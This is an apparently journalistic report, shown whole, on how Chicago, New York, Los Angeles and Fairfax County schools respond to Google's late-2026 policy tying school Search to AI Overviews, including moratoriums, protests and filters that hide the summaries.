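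The risk was probably lower this time. Koul and Rose spoke under their full names, and the signers appealed to Google's mission and the reputation of its products. They asked for an extra setting in Search, which is a milder request than asking the company to give up a government contract. Fear is therefore a less convincing explanation for the missing signatures than lack of time or interest.

The signers do not necessarily oppose AI in schools. They asked for teachers to have a choice, and some of them presumably work on AI themselves. Signing the petition also did not mean endorsing Koul's remarks about executives and profit, which some signers might find unfair.

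### Management's reply

By early December, no outlet had reported that Pichai, Reid or Phillips had replied to the petition. They may have answered staff privately, but neither the union nor Google has said so.

Such silence is not unusual. When about 20 workers carried the layoffs petition around the Mountain View headquarters in July, none of the three senior executives they tried to see was in, so they slid copies under the doors. According to KQED's *4,500 Google Employees Demand Job Security Amid Big Tech Layoffs* (2026), Pichai did not meet the union's leaders that day either, although they described a productive conversation with one of his staff.

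The union can cite one case where staff pressure may have worked. Google has offered more than 70,000 people voluntary exit packages, which pay employees to leave, and the union quotes Pichai as saying that the company introduced them after listening to employees. But buyouts also suit a company that wants fewer staff, whereas a school version of Search without AI would create extra work for Google and, if Koul is right about profit, reduce the AI use it wants.

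Google's closest thing to a reply was a spokesperson's statement to the education news site EdSurge that the company's approach "isn't final" and that it would "continue to listen to feedback and evolve our approach". Young included the remark in the 25 November report on the petition. The spokesperson was not addressing the signers and did not say which part of the approach might change. Google had already promised schools more details before the rollout, so the remark may refer only to those details.

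## Chicago

Chicago Public Schools was already keeping the Gemini chatbot from its students when Google announced the November policy, so the dispute there was mainly about Search. The district wanted Google's links without the AI summaries. A month after the announcement, the district said it would remove the summaries itself.

### The plan to give high schoolers Gemini

Chicago Public Schools (CPS) had planned to add Gemini to high school students' Google Classroom accounts in the 2026–27 school year. Teachers did not learn that the district had dropped the plan until the week before classes began on 24 August, according to *CPS scraps Google Gemini plan for high schoolers this year* (Eng, 2026).

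Illinois Families for Public Schools (IFPS), the parents' group that later organised the Chicago rally, suggested that it had contributed to what it called a "rapid reversal", which it welcomed. It said it had begun spreading word of the rollout just over two weeks earlier. On 13 August it had set up an online tool for parents to write to the district. CPS officials said they had made the decision in May, before the campaign began. They said the district's AI committees had questioned whether schools were ready, and teachers in three schools had tried the chatbot in an early-adopters programme.

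The district's account gives specific reasons, but it doesn't explain why teachers heard nothing until August. Officials also told Chalkbeat that they had only briefly weighed the plan, an understatement given that it had reached a trial in three schools. On its website, Chicago Public Schools listed Gemini as the "District-approved chatbot", with the note "Set to be Released for Back-to-School". That entry may have been meant for staff, since the same list suggested Microsoft Copilot to people who preferred ChatGPT or Claude. CPS probably did drop the plan in the spring and tell few people, in which case parents spent August campaigning against a plan that had already been abandoned. IFPS stuck to its version. In the call for the November rally, Action Network's *No to Big Tech Bullies in Our Schools*, the organisers wrote that CPS had "hastily reversed" the rollout after an uproar from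 families.

Individual high schools could still get the Gemini chatbot. In a district document that Eng quoted, CPS said it would work "directly with individual schools on potential rollouts".

Dropping the plan should also have kept Google's new Gemini tab out of students' Classroom accounts in August, so Google's November promise to leave Gemini off by default changed very little for Chicago.

### What the block covered

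In the days after Google's announcement, CBS News' *Chicago Public Schools blocks generative AI on student account* reported that the district was blocking generative AI tools for students. Seminera called the block recent and said it covered tools including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

Some of the block predated November. Chicago Public Schools (CPS) had already said in its list of approved products, written before the start of a school year, that it blocked unapproved AI products on its network. *Student Access to Generative AI*, an undated CPS page, said students had no direct access to generative AI at school because Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had yet to build safeguards that met the district's expectations for "student safety and equitable use". CPS may have tightened the block in November, or reporters may have noticed an existing rule.

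The block did not cover Google Search, so students who could not open Gemini still saw AI Overviews above their search results and could still use AI Mode. In its call for the rally, IFPS told parents that both features were part of every CPS child's Google account. AI Mode had completed every homework task that Common Sense Media gave it in the summer, so a student who wanted an essay written had little need for the blocked chatbots.

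CPS also kept some AI in its approved classroom programs. The best known is Amira, a reading assistant for elementary schools. IFPS says that dozens of approved applications share student data with AI models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. CPS says that the makers of approved AI tools have signed contracts not to store data from students' and teachers' use or train their models on it. Both could be true, since an application can send a child's words to an outside model whose owner has agreed not to keep them. But a contract is only a promise about how a company will handle data, and in August IFPS was still asking how much data the district shared with Google.

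None of this was based on a binding policy. CPS has issued guidance on AI to its educators since 2024, according to The Chicago Focal's *Chicago Students Could Lose Google Search as District Weighs AI Ultimatum* (2026), and parents can opt their children out of AI tools. The district pointed out to Chalkbeat that the Illinois State Board of Education's own guidelines for districts refer to the CPS guidebook as a model.

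### The district's reply to Google

On 9 November CPS officials told Eng that they had not yet decided how to respond to Google. Within three days, a spokesperson told Seminera that the district was "actively exploring all options to independently suppress" AI Overviews, and that it would "look to other search solutions" if it could not give students Google without the AI feature.

The Chicago Focal, a local site, printed more of the statement in an article credited only to its staff. CPS said it wanted students to keep using Google's search engine, but without "the AI component", and would look elsewhere if "such an arrangement" proved impossible. The word "independently" suggests that CPS expected to manage without Google's help, though "arrangement" might suggest a deal with the company. No outlet has reported negotiations between the two.

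The two reports differ on which Search feature CPS wanted to suppress. Seminera said it was the AI Overview, while The Chicago Focal said it was the search engine's "default AI mode". Seminera's version is safer to rely on, because The Chicago Focal also wrongly reported that Google would switch off Google Classroom itself. Still, a district that wants Search without "the AI component" presumably wants neither feature.

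CPS's first choice was to keep Google Search and hide the AI, but some coverage made its reply sound more defiant than it was. TechSpot's headline, *Chicago schools tell Google they'd rather lose Search*, presented the district's fallback as its decision. Keeping Search is less disruptive for students who rely on it for homework and research, although CPS could change search engines and still keep Classroom, Google Docs and its Chromebooks.

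### Parents, students and the school board

About 30 people joined the Chicago rally, according to TechSpot. Reese Mackey, a third-year student at Kenwood Academy High School, said students "are owed lessons and feedback from the people CPS hired", and described AI as a bot "whose only job is to be a yes man". Mackey objected to AI doing a teacher's work, an objection that would apply equally to Gemini or a tutoring app.

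Kimberly Tobin, who has two young children at Burroughs Elementary, told The Chicago Focal that Google's move felt "like an ultimatum" and gave technology companies more influence than she would like over what children use. She also worried about children's attention when they do most of their work on a screen. But she did not want to remove technology from schools altogether, saying "we want it to be for a purpose."

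Cassie Creswell, who heads IFPS, told Eng it was "fundamentally problematic that a for-profit company is dictating the terms" of technology in schools. Her group and the local chapter of Schools Beyond Screens are asking CPS for a three-year moratorium on AI, a clear and consistent district policy, and limits on screen time in every grade. Hiding the AI summaries in Search would meet the district's stated aim but would not address most of these demands.

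School board members also stood with the protesters. The best evidence of how the board might vote, though, is a pledge that IFPS circulated before the November election, the first in which Chicago voters chose all 21 members. Koumpilova (2026), in *Should Chicago’s school board ban AI for three years?*, set out its terms. Candidates who signed promised to support:

- a three-year ban on the use of AI by both students and educators
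- no screen time at school before third grade, when children are about eight, and limits after that
- a chief privacy officer for the district
- a ban on collecting students' biometric data, such as the voice recordings that literacy software makes.

By 1 September, 23 of the 45 candidates had signed. After the election, Eng counted at least 11 signers among the winners, a bare majority of the 21 seats. The case for the ban relies on a 2026 report by the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, which concluded that the current risks of generative AI in children's education "overshadow its benefits". Creswell told Koumpilova that children can learn everything they need with little technology.

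Several candidates and district officials thought the pledge went too far and would take useful tools away from teachers. Janice Jackson, a former chief executive of CPS who now works at the Aspen Institute, a think tank, told Chalkbeat that an outright ban was "unproductive". She said schools have a responsibility to find ways for children to use AI without doing them "irreparable harm".

CPS already blocks students' chatbots, so a moratorium on the pledge's terms would affect teachers most, because they would lose tools the district now approves for them. It could also threaten programs such as Amira and would prevent the district from giving Gemini to individual high schools.

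Turning a pledge into rules is also harder than signing one. Karen Zaccor, who won re-election to the board, told Eng that she was working on a resolution about generative AI, screen time and privacy with IFPS, Schools Beyond Screens and other parents' groups. She expected to present it "in coming months". It is not yet public whether the resolution will include the full three-year ban.

### The filter promised on 3 December

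Zaccor got a more immediate answer on 3 December, when she asked for an update on Google at a meeting of the board's Student Success Committee. Ed Wagner, the district's chief information officer, said his office would update its filters that night to remove AI summaries from Google Search, test them over the following week, and then apply them across the district. Kelleher (2026) reported the exchange the next day in *Parents Push Limits on AI, Screens*, published in Board Rule, a newsletter about the Chicago school board, and noted that Los Angeles had already taken the same step.

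Wagner said his office had also begun to look at other search engines as a fallback and was "already having some conversations with some of the folks out there", but he named no companies.

Once the November policy takes effect, CPS will have to turn on Google Search with AI included and rely on its own filter to hide the AI summaries from students. If the filter works, the district can keep Search and formally meet Google's condition, while students see something close to what the protesters had asked for. But CPS would have no control over changes to Google's results page, and any change could bring the summaries back until someone updated the filter.

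It is also unclear whether the filter will block AI Mode, the chatbot-style tab. Wagner promised to remove the summaries, and Kelleher's report does not mention AI Mode. If students can still open it, the filter will remove answers they did not ask for but do little about the homework problem.

CPS was working on a wider AI policy with the Council of the Great City Schools, an association of large urban districts, and intended to bring it to the board, but Kelleher gave no date. Jennifer Toure, a parent at Nettlehorst, a Chicago school, told the committee that her young children had mentioned watching TV or doing an online lesson in class, which nobody had told her about. She asked for policies on screens and AI that are based on research, support school staff and are realistic about the world children are growing up in. Macquline King, the superintendent, replied that CPS would have to work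 with its "labor partners", chiefly the Chicago Teachers Union, on telling parents how much screen time their children get.

Kelleher's article of 4 December is the latest report of what CPS has done. By then the district had promised to suppress AI Overviews but had not finished its week of filter tests, which would run until about 10 December. It had not changed its search engine. Kelleher reported no vote on Google or AI and "no word on an AI moratorium". The newly elected board, which may have a majority for a moratorium, had not yet taken office.

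## New York City

New York City had a formal ban on generative AI for its younger students in place two months before Google announced the November policy. The ban did not remove AI from Google Search, so city officials spent the autumn trying to do that, first by asking Google and then without Google's help.

### The moratorium

Mayor Zohran Mamdani and the schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, announced the moratorium on 2 September 2026. For the 2026–27 school year, students from 2-K (the city's classes for two-year-olds) through eighth grade (about age 13) may not use any software with "student-facing" generative AI, meaning AI that students use themselves. The moratorium covers nearly 600,000 children, or two-thirds of enrolment, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's announcement, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026).

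The city made exceptions for students with disabilities who need assistive technology, students learning English, and career programs such as computer science. *NYC's DOE AI Ban?* (Hidalgo, 2026), a guide from the civic technology group BetaNYC, also lists e-books, coding software and some assessments as exceptions. Teachers can still use AI to plan lessons, translate and write messages, but not to grade work, decide whether a student moves up a grade, or counsel a student in crisis.

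Parents had pressed for a ban since before Mamdani took office. In March the education department published AI guidelines that, in Hidalgo's view, restricted nothing. GovTech's *New York City Council Asks Schools to Pause AI Adoption* (2026) reported that in June, 29 of the 51 City Council members signed a letter to the mayor saying the guidelines neglected student privacy and had too little input from parents and teachers.

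Mamdani said he had yet to see a study showing that AI helps elementary and middle school students, apart from research paid for by companies that stand to profit. He compared AI to a stove, which a 6-year-old is too young to use safely but a 16-year-old can learn to use.

The city also promised to drop more than 38 programs that schools had been using, or to switch off their AI. These included Amira, the reading assistant that Chicago kept. With classes due to start on 10 September, key details were still missing, including which tools the ban affected, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026).

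### High schools and the five pilots

The moratorium does not cover high school students, but the city still restricts their use of AI. Hidalgo notes that the city blocks ChatGPT, Claude and similar services in every grade. It also bans companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, and allows no exemptions. Every high school student must take two 45-minute classes a year on AI's risks, biases and effects on careers. Those in career programs can use AI under a teacher's supervision.

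The city also planned to let up to 50,000 high school students try five AI programs, in no more than five classes per school and with a trained teacher present. It described 50,000 as about 5% of its students, but the pilots could reach about one in six of its roughly 300,000 high school students.

| Pilot | What students do with it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Quill | Close reading and use of evidence in English classes | 15 minutes a week |
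| Edia | Maths problems with step-by-step coaching | 20 minutes a week |
| Brisk Teaching | Practice on texts or videos the teacher has chosen | 10 to 20 minutes, once or twice a week |
| Playlab | Assignments in several subjects, including checking AI output for bias | Two assignments per marking period |
| Intel AI-Ready Schools | Semester-long projects on community problems | One class period a week |

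Mamdani said that none of the five was a chatbot.

Google may have funded some of the city's AI pilots. The coalition against AI in the city's schools described Google as "the funder behind several of the pilots" in its call for the 11 November rally (Action Network, *Tell Google*, 2026). It did not say which pilots or how much money Google gave. City Hall named no funders in its announcement, and nobody else has confirmed the claim. The coalition's wording could mean that Google is paying for the pilots themselves or that it once gave money to the organisations that make the programs. Paying for the pilots would be more awkward for the mayor, who had just dismissed research sponsored by AI companies.

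### What the coalition wants

The coalition, A.I. Moratorium for NYC Schools (AIM), welcomed the September ban as a "step in the right direction", according to Tech Policy Press' *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. But it wants a total ban, so its main local demand now concerns high schools. In its petition, *Cancel the High School Pilots* (2026), AIM asks Mamdani and Samuels to call off the trials and insists that high school students "are not guinea pigs for big tech".

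The city's policy fell short of what some campaigners had sought. In an earlier petition, *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, Haimson had asked for a ban twice as long as the city's. She also wanted the city to sign no new contracts for products that use AI and to pause AI products that mine students' data. The city's ban limits what students can use, but teachers can still use AI.

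Kelly Clancy, the coalition's best-known member, also wants schools to depend less on Google. She told Gould that the dispute was a "perfect time" to start (*NYC schools' standoff with Google over AI raises prospect of no search*, 2026). She suggested teaching children the fundamentals of research and spending some of the money on school libraries and books.

Some of the coalition's supporters doubt that Mamdani will go that far. At the New York rally, a member carried a sign quoting the mayor on Google, and Pak urged readers to make sure he lived up to those words by cancelling the pilots.

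### Support for AI in schools

Reporters have not quoted any New York official or parents' group that wants schools to keep Search with its AI summaries. Julie Samuels, who runs Tech:NYC, an association of technology companies in the city, came closest to this position. In September, before the November policy, she recommended giving high school students more than an hour a week with AI career tools in the future. She also called for strong safeguards and praised the city for listening to all sides, but she did not mention Search.

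Mamdani said in September that teenagers were growing up in an "AI-saturated world" and that it would be irresponsible not to prepare them for it, which is part of the case for letting older students see AI. Learning to doubt AI Overviews is arguably good preparation, since students will see one nearly every time they search at home. The city prefers to teach this skepticism in a supervised class.

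Others argue that a ban is impractical. Experts told Education Week (2026) in September that some forms of generative AI may be almost unavoidable, because companies have built them into ordinary graphics and translation tools. Clancy called the conclusion that schools therefore shouldn't try "a lazy argument."

### AI summaries during the ban

At the September press conference, a reporter asked what would happen to products with AI built deep into them, such as Google Gemini. Ailish Brady, the mayor's senior adviser for education, answered that the city would turn the AI off wherever it could. She said a product whose AI could not be turned off would be "taken off the board entirely in our schools" (NYC Mayor's Office transcript, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026).

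The city left Google Search on for students. Applying that rule strictly would have meant blocking Search from the first day of school, because even then Google offered no setting to remove AI Overviews. On 6 November the city's schools spokesperson, Nicole Brownstein, told Gould that the city had disabled the Gemini chatbot and AI Mode on students' Chromebooks. AI Overviews still appeared in students' search results, and the city had asked Google to turn them off.

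Children under the moratorium therefore saw AI summaries for at least eight weeks of the school year. This violated the city's own ban, and Google's announcement did not cause the violation. The city may have judged that removing Search from every classroom was worse than tolerating the summaries while it negotiated.

### Mamdani's accusation

Mamdani responded on X on 3 November, the day of the announcement, writing that Google was "trying to use its monopoly power to force AI into our public schools". He added, "No corporation should have the power to dictate how we teach our children." He said that public schools are there for their students and not to make technology companies richer.

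Sunny K S (2026), in *Accept AI or Lose Search?*, described such remarks as political criticism, not a finding that Google broke the law. The city's schools rely heavily on Google. Gould reported that the schools have 1.3 million Chromebooks, about 500,000 of them assigned to individual students. Clancy thought Google was betting that the city would find it too hard to leave Google.

But the November policy does not threaten the Chromebooks or Classroom, and a search engine is easier to replace than either. Alex Bores, a member of the state assembly, pointed out that DuckDuckGo, a smaller rival, lets people opt in or out of AI in search. He took this as proof that Google could do the same. This also suggests that Google has less power to force AI on the city through Search than Mamdani suggested.

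Google did not publicly answer the mayor. Its post on X that day was addressed to schools in general, and the company did not respond to Gould's questions about New York. Meanwhile, the education department was contacting Google and could not yet say how the policy would affect search in its schools.

### Whether the moratorium and the November policy collide

Once the November policy takes effect, an administrator who turns on Google Search for elementary or middle school students will also turn on AI Overviews, which the city's moratorium forbids. If the administrator does nothing, the city will comply with the moratorium, but those students won't have Google Search.

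Sunny K S reported that Google plans two versions of Search for schools in early 2027, one with AI Overviews and one with Guided Learning. Google's post on X suggests instead that it will add step-by-step help to AI Mode and AI Overviews. Either way, students would be reading text from generative AI, so the moratorium would rule out Guided Learning through eighth grade.

The moratorium does not apply to high schools. Google's controls let administrators choose different settings for different groups of students, so New York could turn Search on for its roughly 300,000 high school students and leave it off for younger students without breaking the moratorium.

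It would still fit badly with the rest of the city's policy. Brady made no exception for high schools when she said that products with permanent AI would have to go. The city generally lets high school students use AI only under a teacher's supervision or for a particular need, such as a disability. A tenth grader who sees an AI Overview while looking up the French Revolution doesn't meet either condition. But the high school rules are less strict than the moratorium, and a mayor who wants teenagers to learn about AI could relax them for Search and keep his ban for younger children.

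The conflict could also last only about six months. Google intends to start its policy in early 2027, and the moratorium ends with the school year that June unless the city extends it. A panel that includes students, parents, teachers, union representatives and Julie Samuels of Tech:NYC is studying the moratorium and the pilots, and will recommend what to do in later years.

### The chancellor's workaround

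On 3 December, Chancellor Samuels said the city had turned off the AI features in Google Search. *Can your child still access Google AI on school devices?* (Zimmer, 2026) reported that Google had refused to remove AI from the search tools students use, and that the city had found a workaround "for now". Samuels said "We will not budge on our values", and talks with the company were continuing.

The city probably made the change, or at least made it public, only shortly before. On 27 November, Ortutay and colleagues called Los Angeles the largest district to have sidelined Google, which would have been wrong if New York, a bigger district, was already known to have done so.

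New York students could therefore still use Google Search without the AI in early December. To keep this arrangement under the November policy, the city, like Chicago, will have to turn on Search with AI and rely on its workaround to hide the AI. If the workaround fails, New York has less freedom than Chicago because it would again be breaking its own moratorium.

Samuels said the city was also considering other search engines, but officials gave no timeline for a decision. Zimmer thought a switch would be difficult because schools rely heavily on Google Classroom, though they could keep Classroom and change only the search engine. The city would still have to check that a replacement met city standards, including those on AI.

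Naveed Hasan is a member of the Panel for Educational Policy, which votes on the school system's contracts. To prevent another dispute of this kind, he told Gould, the city should consider contract terms that require technology companies to get its permission before changing software it has already bought. The panel could use such terms with any supplier, but they would help in this dispute only if Google agreed to them.

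## Los Angeles

The Los Angeles Unified School District removed AI Overviews from students' search results in mid-November, more than two weeks before officials in New York and Chicago announced similar fixes on 3 December. Students could still use the rest of Google Search. Los Angeles is the country's second-largest district, and its ban on student AI is broader than New York's because it covers every grade.

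### The September ban

District officials announced the ban on 2 September, the same day as New York's. It lasts for the current school year. Blume (2026) described it in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* as another in a series of decisions to limit computer use in classrooms. An estimated 378,000 students lost access to generative AI on district laptops and tablets, according to Dale's *LAUSD students barred from AI use*, written for the local public broadcaster LAist. The Associated Press puts enrolment at half a million, a figure that may include independently run charter schools.

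Until then, students aged 13 and older could use AI tools under school supervision after completing a lesson on "digital citizenship". In June the school board had voted for the most extensive limits on student screen time in the country at that point, but the limits did not cover AI. The board instead created a temporary committee on generative AI, chaired by board member Kelly Gonez. The committee is due to recommend a policy by the end of the 2026–27 school year, a district spokesperson told the trade site K-12 Dive.

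District staff revealed the ban at the committee's first meeting, surprising the board members there. Nick Melvoin, one of the three board members on the committee, said he didn't think the ban was "well-publicized". Gonez largely agreed with it but did not expect "a pause for forever".

Parents from Schools Beyond Screens, which campaigns against classroom technology, had come to ask for a moratorium and had to change their speeches at the podium. Sandra Martinez Roe began by saying they were "asking" the district to act, then corrected herself and thanked it. In April she had told Education Week that generative AI was "not properly vetted" and that the district should spend its money on nurses, therapists and teaching assistants.

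On district Chromebooks, the district enforces the ban with Lightspeed, a third-party filter that blocks any website or app it classifies as an AI tool. A comparable program covers tablets. The block also applies when students sign in to their district profile on their own computer, but Dale noted that the district cannot otherwise stop them from using AI for schoolwork on a personal device.

A filter of this kind can block a chatbot's website, but AI Overviews appear on ordinary search results pages, which is probably why they remained after the ban. The district removed AI Mode from student devices at the start of the school year, although teachers and other staff kept it. Students continued to see AI Overviews for more than ten weeks after 2 September. Los Angeles, like New York, tolerated in Search something it had prohibited elsewhere.

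### The committee meeting of 13 November

By 10 November, the district had said only that it was reviewing the policy Google had announced (Yu, 2026, *How will LAUSD respond to Google’s AI mandate?*). Lila Byock, founder of Schools Beyond Screens, told LA School Report that Google was "refusing to take no for an answer" and called the policy a desperate attempt to keep its "stranglehold on public education".

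The board's AI committee met on Friday 13 November, two days after the rallies. The schedule LAist published in September listed only Wednesday meetings, with none between 21 October and 9 December. The committee may have added a meeting because of Google's announcement or moved the October one.

At the meeting, Gonez called the policy a "very cynical effort to really hold school districts hostage". Merod also quoted her as saying that "the timing is not coincidental". She argued that the country's two largest districts had taken a stand against student AI, and then one of the largest technology companies had told them they must have it.

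Google's post on X on 3 November partly supports this. The company said it was making the changes "to address the feedback we've heard from educators in recent months", so it too linked the policy to what schools had been doing. But Google had no setting to remove AI Overviews in July either, before both moratoriums. In November it changed the penalty for refusing them. Gonez also overstated how much Google was forcing districts, since a district may leave everything off. Whether that amounts to holding a district hostage depends on how badly it needs Google Search.

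Jack Kelanic, the Los Angeles district's chief information officer, said he understood that Google planned to embed AI more deeply in its education products. He added, to applause, that the district was not bound to those products if officials decided the changes did not fit its priorities. "We have choices," he said. "We can change the default search engine literally overnight."

Kelanic's claim about the setting is plausible, because a browser uses its default search engine when a student types a question into the address bar. Choosing a replacement would take longer, because the district would need to check whether each option complied with its own ban.

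### The date of Kelanic's remark

Kelanic probably made the remark at the 13 November meeting, although the published reports suggest later dates. In an Associated Press report published on 27 November, Ortutay and colleagues wrote that he spoke at a committee meeting on AI "last week". Counted from publication, that would be the week of 16 November, after AI Overviews had disappeared. TechSpot's *Google says AI can't be separated from Search* (2026) repeated "last week" on 30 November, which would move the remark to the week of Thanksgiving. TechSpot was retelling the AP story, so its article isn't independent evidence of the date.

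The 13th fits better, partly because the committee's meeting that day is the only one in November for which any of these reports gives a date. The AP reporters may also have written most of their article a week before it ran. They mention the Google employees' petition, which became public on 19 November, and if they were writing on the 19th or 20th, "last week" would have been correct for the 13th.

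The content of the remark supports the same conclusion. In the reported passages, Kelanic said the district had already disabled AI Mode and could change search engines. He did not mention removing AI Overviews, which a chief information officer probably would have done if his district had just removed them. A second meeting on Wednesday 18 November would explain the AP's wording, but no report mentions one.

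If the 13th is right, Kelanic described a possible change of search engine on Friday, and by Monday the district had chosen something milder.

### How AI Overviews disappeared

By Monday 16 November, students searching with Google on district devices no longer saw the summaries. The district had not told students or parents about the change. "It was the talk of the playground," said Bridie Lee, a leader of the Los Angeles branch of Schools Beyond Screens.

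To check for itself, the group asked parents for videos of their children's laptop screens. The videos showed Google results with no AI Overview. Activists then contacted the district, which confirmed that it had disabled the feature.

Ortutay and colleagues wrote on 27 November that the district had acted "quietly" and had made no formal announcement. That is fair, but the change was already public. On Wednesday 18 November, within about two days of the block, officials said they had disabled AI Overviews for students, according to KFI AM 640's *LAUSD Disables Google AI Overviews, Reviews Google Search* (2026), a report from the local wire agency City News Service. They also said they were still evaluating whether Google Search and other digital tools supported learning, which left open whether the district would keep Google Search at all.

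The district told the AP that it had temporarily suspended AI Overviews to make sure that students' experiences were "age-appropriate and safe". That is a reasonable explanation for removing the summaries, given the summer's test results, but it does little to explain why the district removed them in mid-November, because the same concern applied when it blocked the chatbots in September. The part of the statement that the AP reported includes no explanation of what had changed since then.

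The district did not disclose which tool it had used. It said it continually evaluates its digital safeguards, "including third-party tools", and the AP reporters inferred from this that it had likely used one. By 1 December Merod was writing that Los Angeles had "reportedly" used a third-party app, but nobody had published further evidence. The inference is still a good one, because Google offers no such setting and the district already had a filter on its Chromebooks. Lightspeed is the obvious candidate, but the district named it only in connection with the September ban and could have used another product for the summaries.

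The district also did not say how long "temporarily" meant. The suspension could last until the moratorium ends, the board adopts an AI policy, or Google offers something the district prefers. Lee had no information on this either.

It is also uncertain whether the block reaches every student. Hunt (2026), in *Lausd blocks Google AI overview on student computers*, wrote that it covered "most" students but did not say who was left out. The article dated the change to the week of 30 November, two weeks after it happened, so its other details need some caution. The AP said simply that the block applied to school-issued devices.

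### Whether the protest caused the change

Schools Beyond Screens LA claimed the block as a victory. In a statement that Hunt quoted, Lee said that members had fought back against Google's ultimatum "and we won!" She also credited the district with using its power as a public body against a company that she said was trying to control the district's AI policy.

The timing supports her case. The rally in Venice took place earlier that week. On Friday, several of the group's members spoke at the committee meeting, where the chair also attacked Google. The summaries were gone by Monday. District staff work for an elected board, and they had just heard parents and a board member object to the same policy.

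But staff could have decided to remove AI Overviews before anyone spoke on 13 November, since they had been reviewing Google's policy for days. At the September meeting, members of the same group came to ask the same committee for a moratorium and found that the district had already imposed one. Someone who knew only the dates could easily have concluded that their speeches caused it.

The speed of the change gives some support to this. Chicago allowed a week to test its filter, and if Los Angeles took similar care, it must have started before the meeting. But it may have taken less care, or had a filter that needed only one new setting. Lee's surprise suggests at least that officials did not publicly promise the group anything on the Friday.

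Google's announcement is more likely than the speeches to have prompted the district to remove AI Overviews. The district left them in place for the first two months of its ban, then removed them within two weeks of 3 November. Few people had discussed this gap in the ban before the announcement, but afterwards it was national news and the district had to decide what to do about it. The announcement also led to the protests, however, so the dates are not enough to separate the effects of the two.

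The group had pressed the district for limits on screen time and a moratorium on student AI. In June, a board resolution created the committee where Gonez and the parents later spoke. The group's pressure probably made the district more willing to act against Google in November, but there is no good evidence that the speeches on the 13th made it act that weekend. Only district staff could say when they made the decision.

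### Google's reaction and the start of the November policy

Google had not publicly reacted to the Los Angeles block by early December. It gave the AP a statement for the article that reported the block, but the published part did not mention Los Angeles. According to Hunt, the district said it had an open dialogue with Google and the company had played no role in the change. If so, Los Angeles did not get a private exemption from the rule that other districts face.

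No report suggests that Google has tried to defeat the block. A redesign of the results page could break it by accident, as it could Chicago's filter. TechSpot pointed out this weakness in such workarounds generally.

Under the November policy, the district will have to either turn Search on, accepting the AI features on paper, or let students lose access to Search. It has been able to avoid this choice so far, and it has not said what it will do. The table shows what students would see if the district took no action, and if it turned Search on and kept its blocks.

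| On student devices | September to mid-November 2026 | Since 16 November | New policy, district does nothing | New policy, Search on and blocks still working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Google results | Available | Available | Unavailable | Available |
| AI Overviews | Visible | Hidden | Unavailable | Hidden |
| AI Mode | Disabled | Disabled | Unavailable | Disabled |

The last column is close to what Los Angeles has now, so it is probably the easiest course for a district that wants to keep Google. It would not clearly break the moratorium, since students can't use a summary they never see. But the district would have no fallback within Google's rules if the block failed. It also couldn't turn Search on for high schools alone, as New York could, because the Los Angeles ban covers high schools too.

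LA School Report wrote that Google will make Guided Learning the default in the school version of Search. The ban would seem to cover it, but a block designed to hide AI Overviews might not hide it.

The committee's next scheduled meetings are on 9 December and 20 January. If Google begins in January, as the same article reported, the December meeting could be the committee's last before students lose Search by default. Staff may act before that meeting, since they imposed the September ban, and appear to have removed AI Overviews, without the board.

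## Fairfax County and other districts

Fairfax County Public Schools in Virginia, the country's ninth-largest district, was hiding Google's AI summaries from students before Google announced the November policy. The district had developed a browser plug-in to remove them from search results. The Wall Street Journal reported on the plug-in in September, as Rubin noted in an article about districts that had found their own ways to avoid the AI.

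### The Fairfax plug-in

The district has not given a date for the plug-in, but a school board debate in July suggests why it wanted one. On 16 July the board banned generative AI for elementary school students, according to FFXnow's *Fairfax County School Board approves restrictions on generative AI, digital devices* (2026). The ban was hard to define because many ordinary tools now include AI. FFXnow's first example was a Google search, and Robyn Lady, the board's chair, asked how a school would turn off the spell check in Word. Fairfax may have built the plug-in that summer to make the ban workable, or may already have had it.

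Reporters have said that the plug-in hides the AI-generated answer in students' search results, but not whether it also removes AI Mode. Fairfax has not published the code.

No one has reported how many students have the plug-in, either. Fairfax has worked since the 2020–21 school year to give every student a device, according to Fairfax County Public Schools' *Executive Limitation 12 Monitoring Report* (2025). The plug-in could therefore reach nearly the whole district, or it could be running only in elementary schools, where the ban applies.

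Reporters have not described any failures of the plug-in, but the district has not published any tests of it. The plug-in does not cover students' personal laptops. Lady said more students had been bringing their own devices since the district tightened the rules on its Chromebooks, and that there was "no way to control it". The board voted at the same meeting to stop students using personal devices for schoolwork during lessons.

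Fairfax supports some uses of AI. Fairfax County Public Schools' *FCPS Forward* names Google as a partner in the district's AI initiative, and last year the district joined a trial of ChatGPT for teachers. The original motion in July would have banned generative AI for older students too, but the board settled on restrictions for them. Some members wanted to protect projects like an award-winning app that students at Robinson Secondary School had built to analyse bias in news stories.

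The district told Rubin in November that it was "reviewing" Google's changes, and it has not said whether it will turn Search on. Two projects from July could affect the decision. The superintendent, Michelle Reid, must give the board a list of all generative AI tools on school laptops and tablets by 14 January, about when Google's policy may begin. The district is also preparing to try an "allow list" in six schools, where students could open only websites that staff had approved. Students would have no Google Search unless Google were on the list, and if it were, they would still see AI Overviews without the plug-in.

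### Hiding the summary with an extension

This kind of plug-in, also called an extension, changes the results page after it reaches the student's browser. When a student searches for "mitochondria", the example Altavena used, Google sends back a page with an AI Overview at the top. The overview has a diagram and a short list of what mitochondria do, and cites Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica. The extension removes the overview, and the student sees the ordinary links underneath.

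Google still writes the summary and sends it to the laptop. The developer of one such tool warns in Mozilla's catalogue of Firefox extensions that the summary may appear briefly on a slow connection before it disappears.

Jim Tyler, the technology director of Niles Community Schools in Michigan, built a free extension, available in Google's Chrome Web Store, that any district can use. Tyler (2026), in *Hide AI Overview*, says it removes both AI Overviews and AI Mode so that students "engage with primary sources". His instructions explain how to install it across a district through Google's Admin console and stop students from turning it off. Rubin could not determine whether any school was using it. Chromeboard's *Hide Ai Overview* (2026), an entry in a directory of extensions, lists more than 2,000 users, but most of them could be Niles's own students.

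An extension can remove only what it recognises, and Tyler's instructions warn that Google changes the page often.

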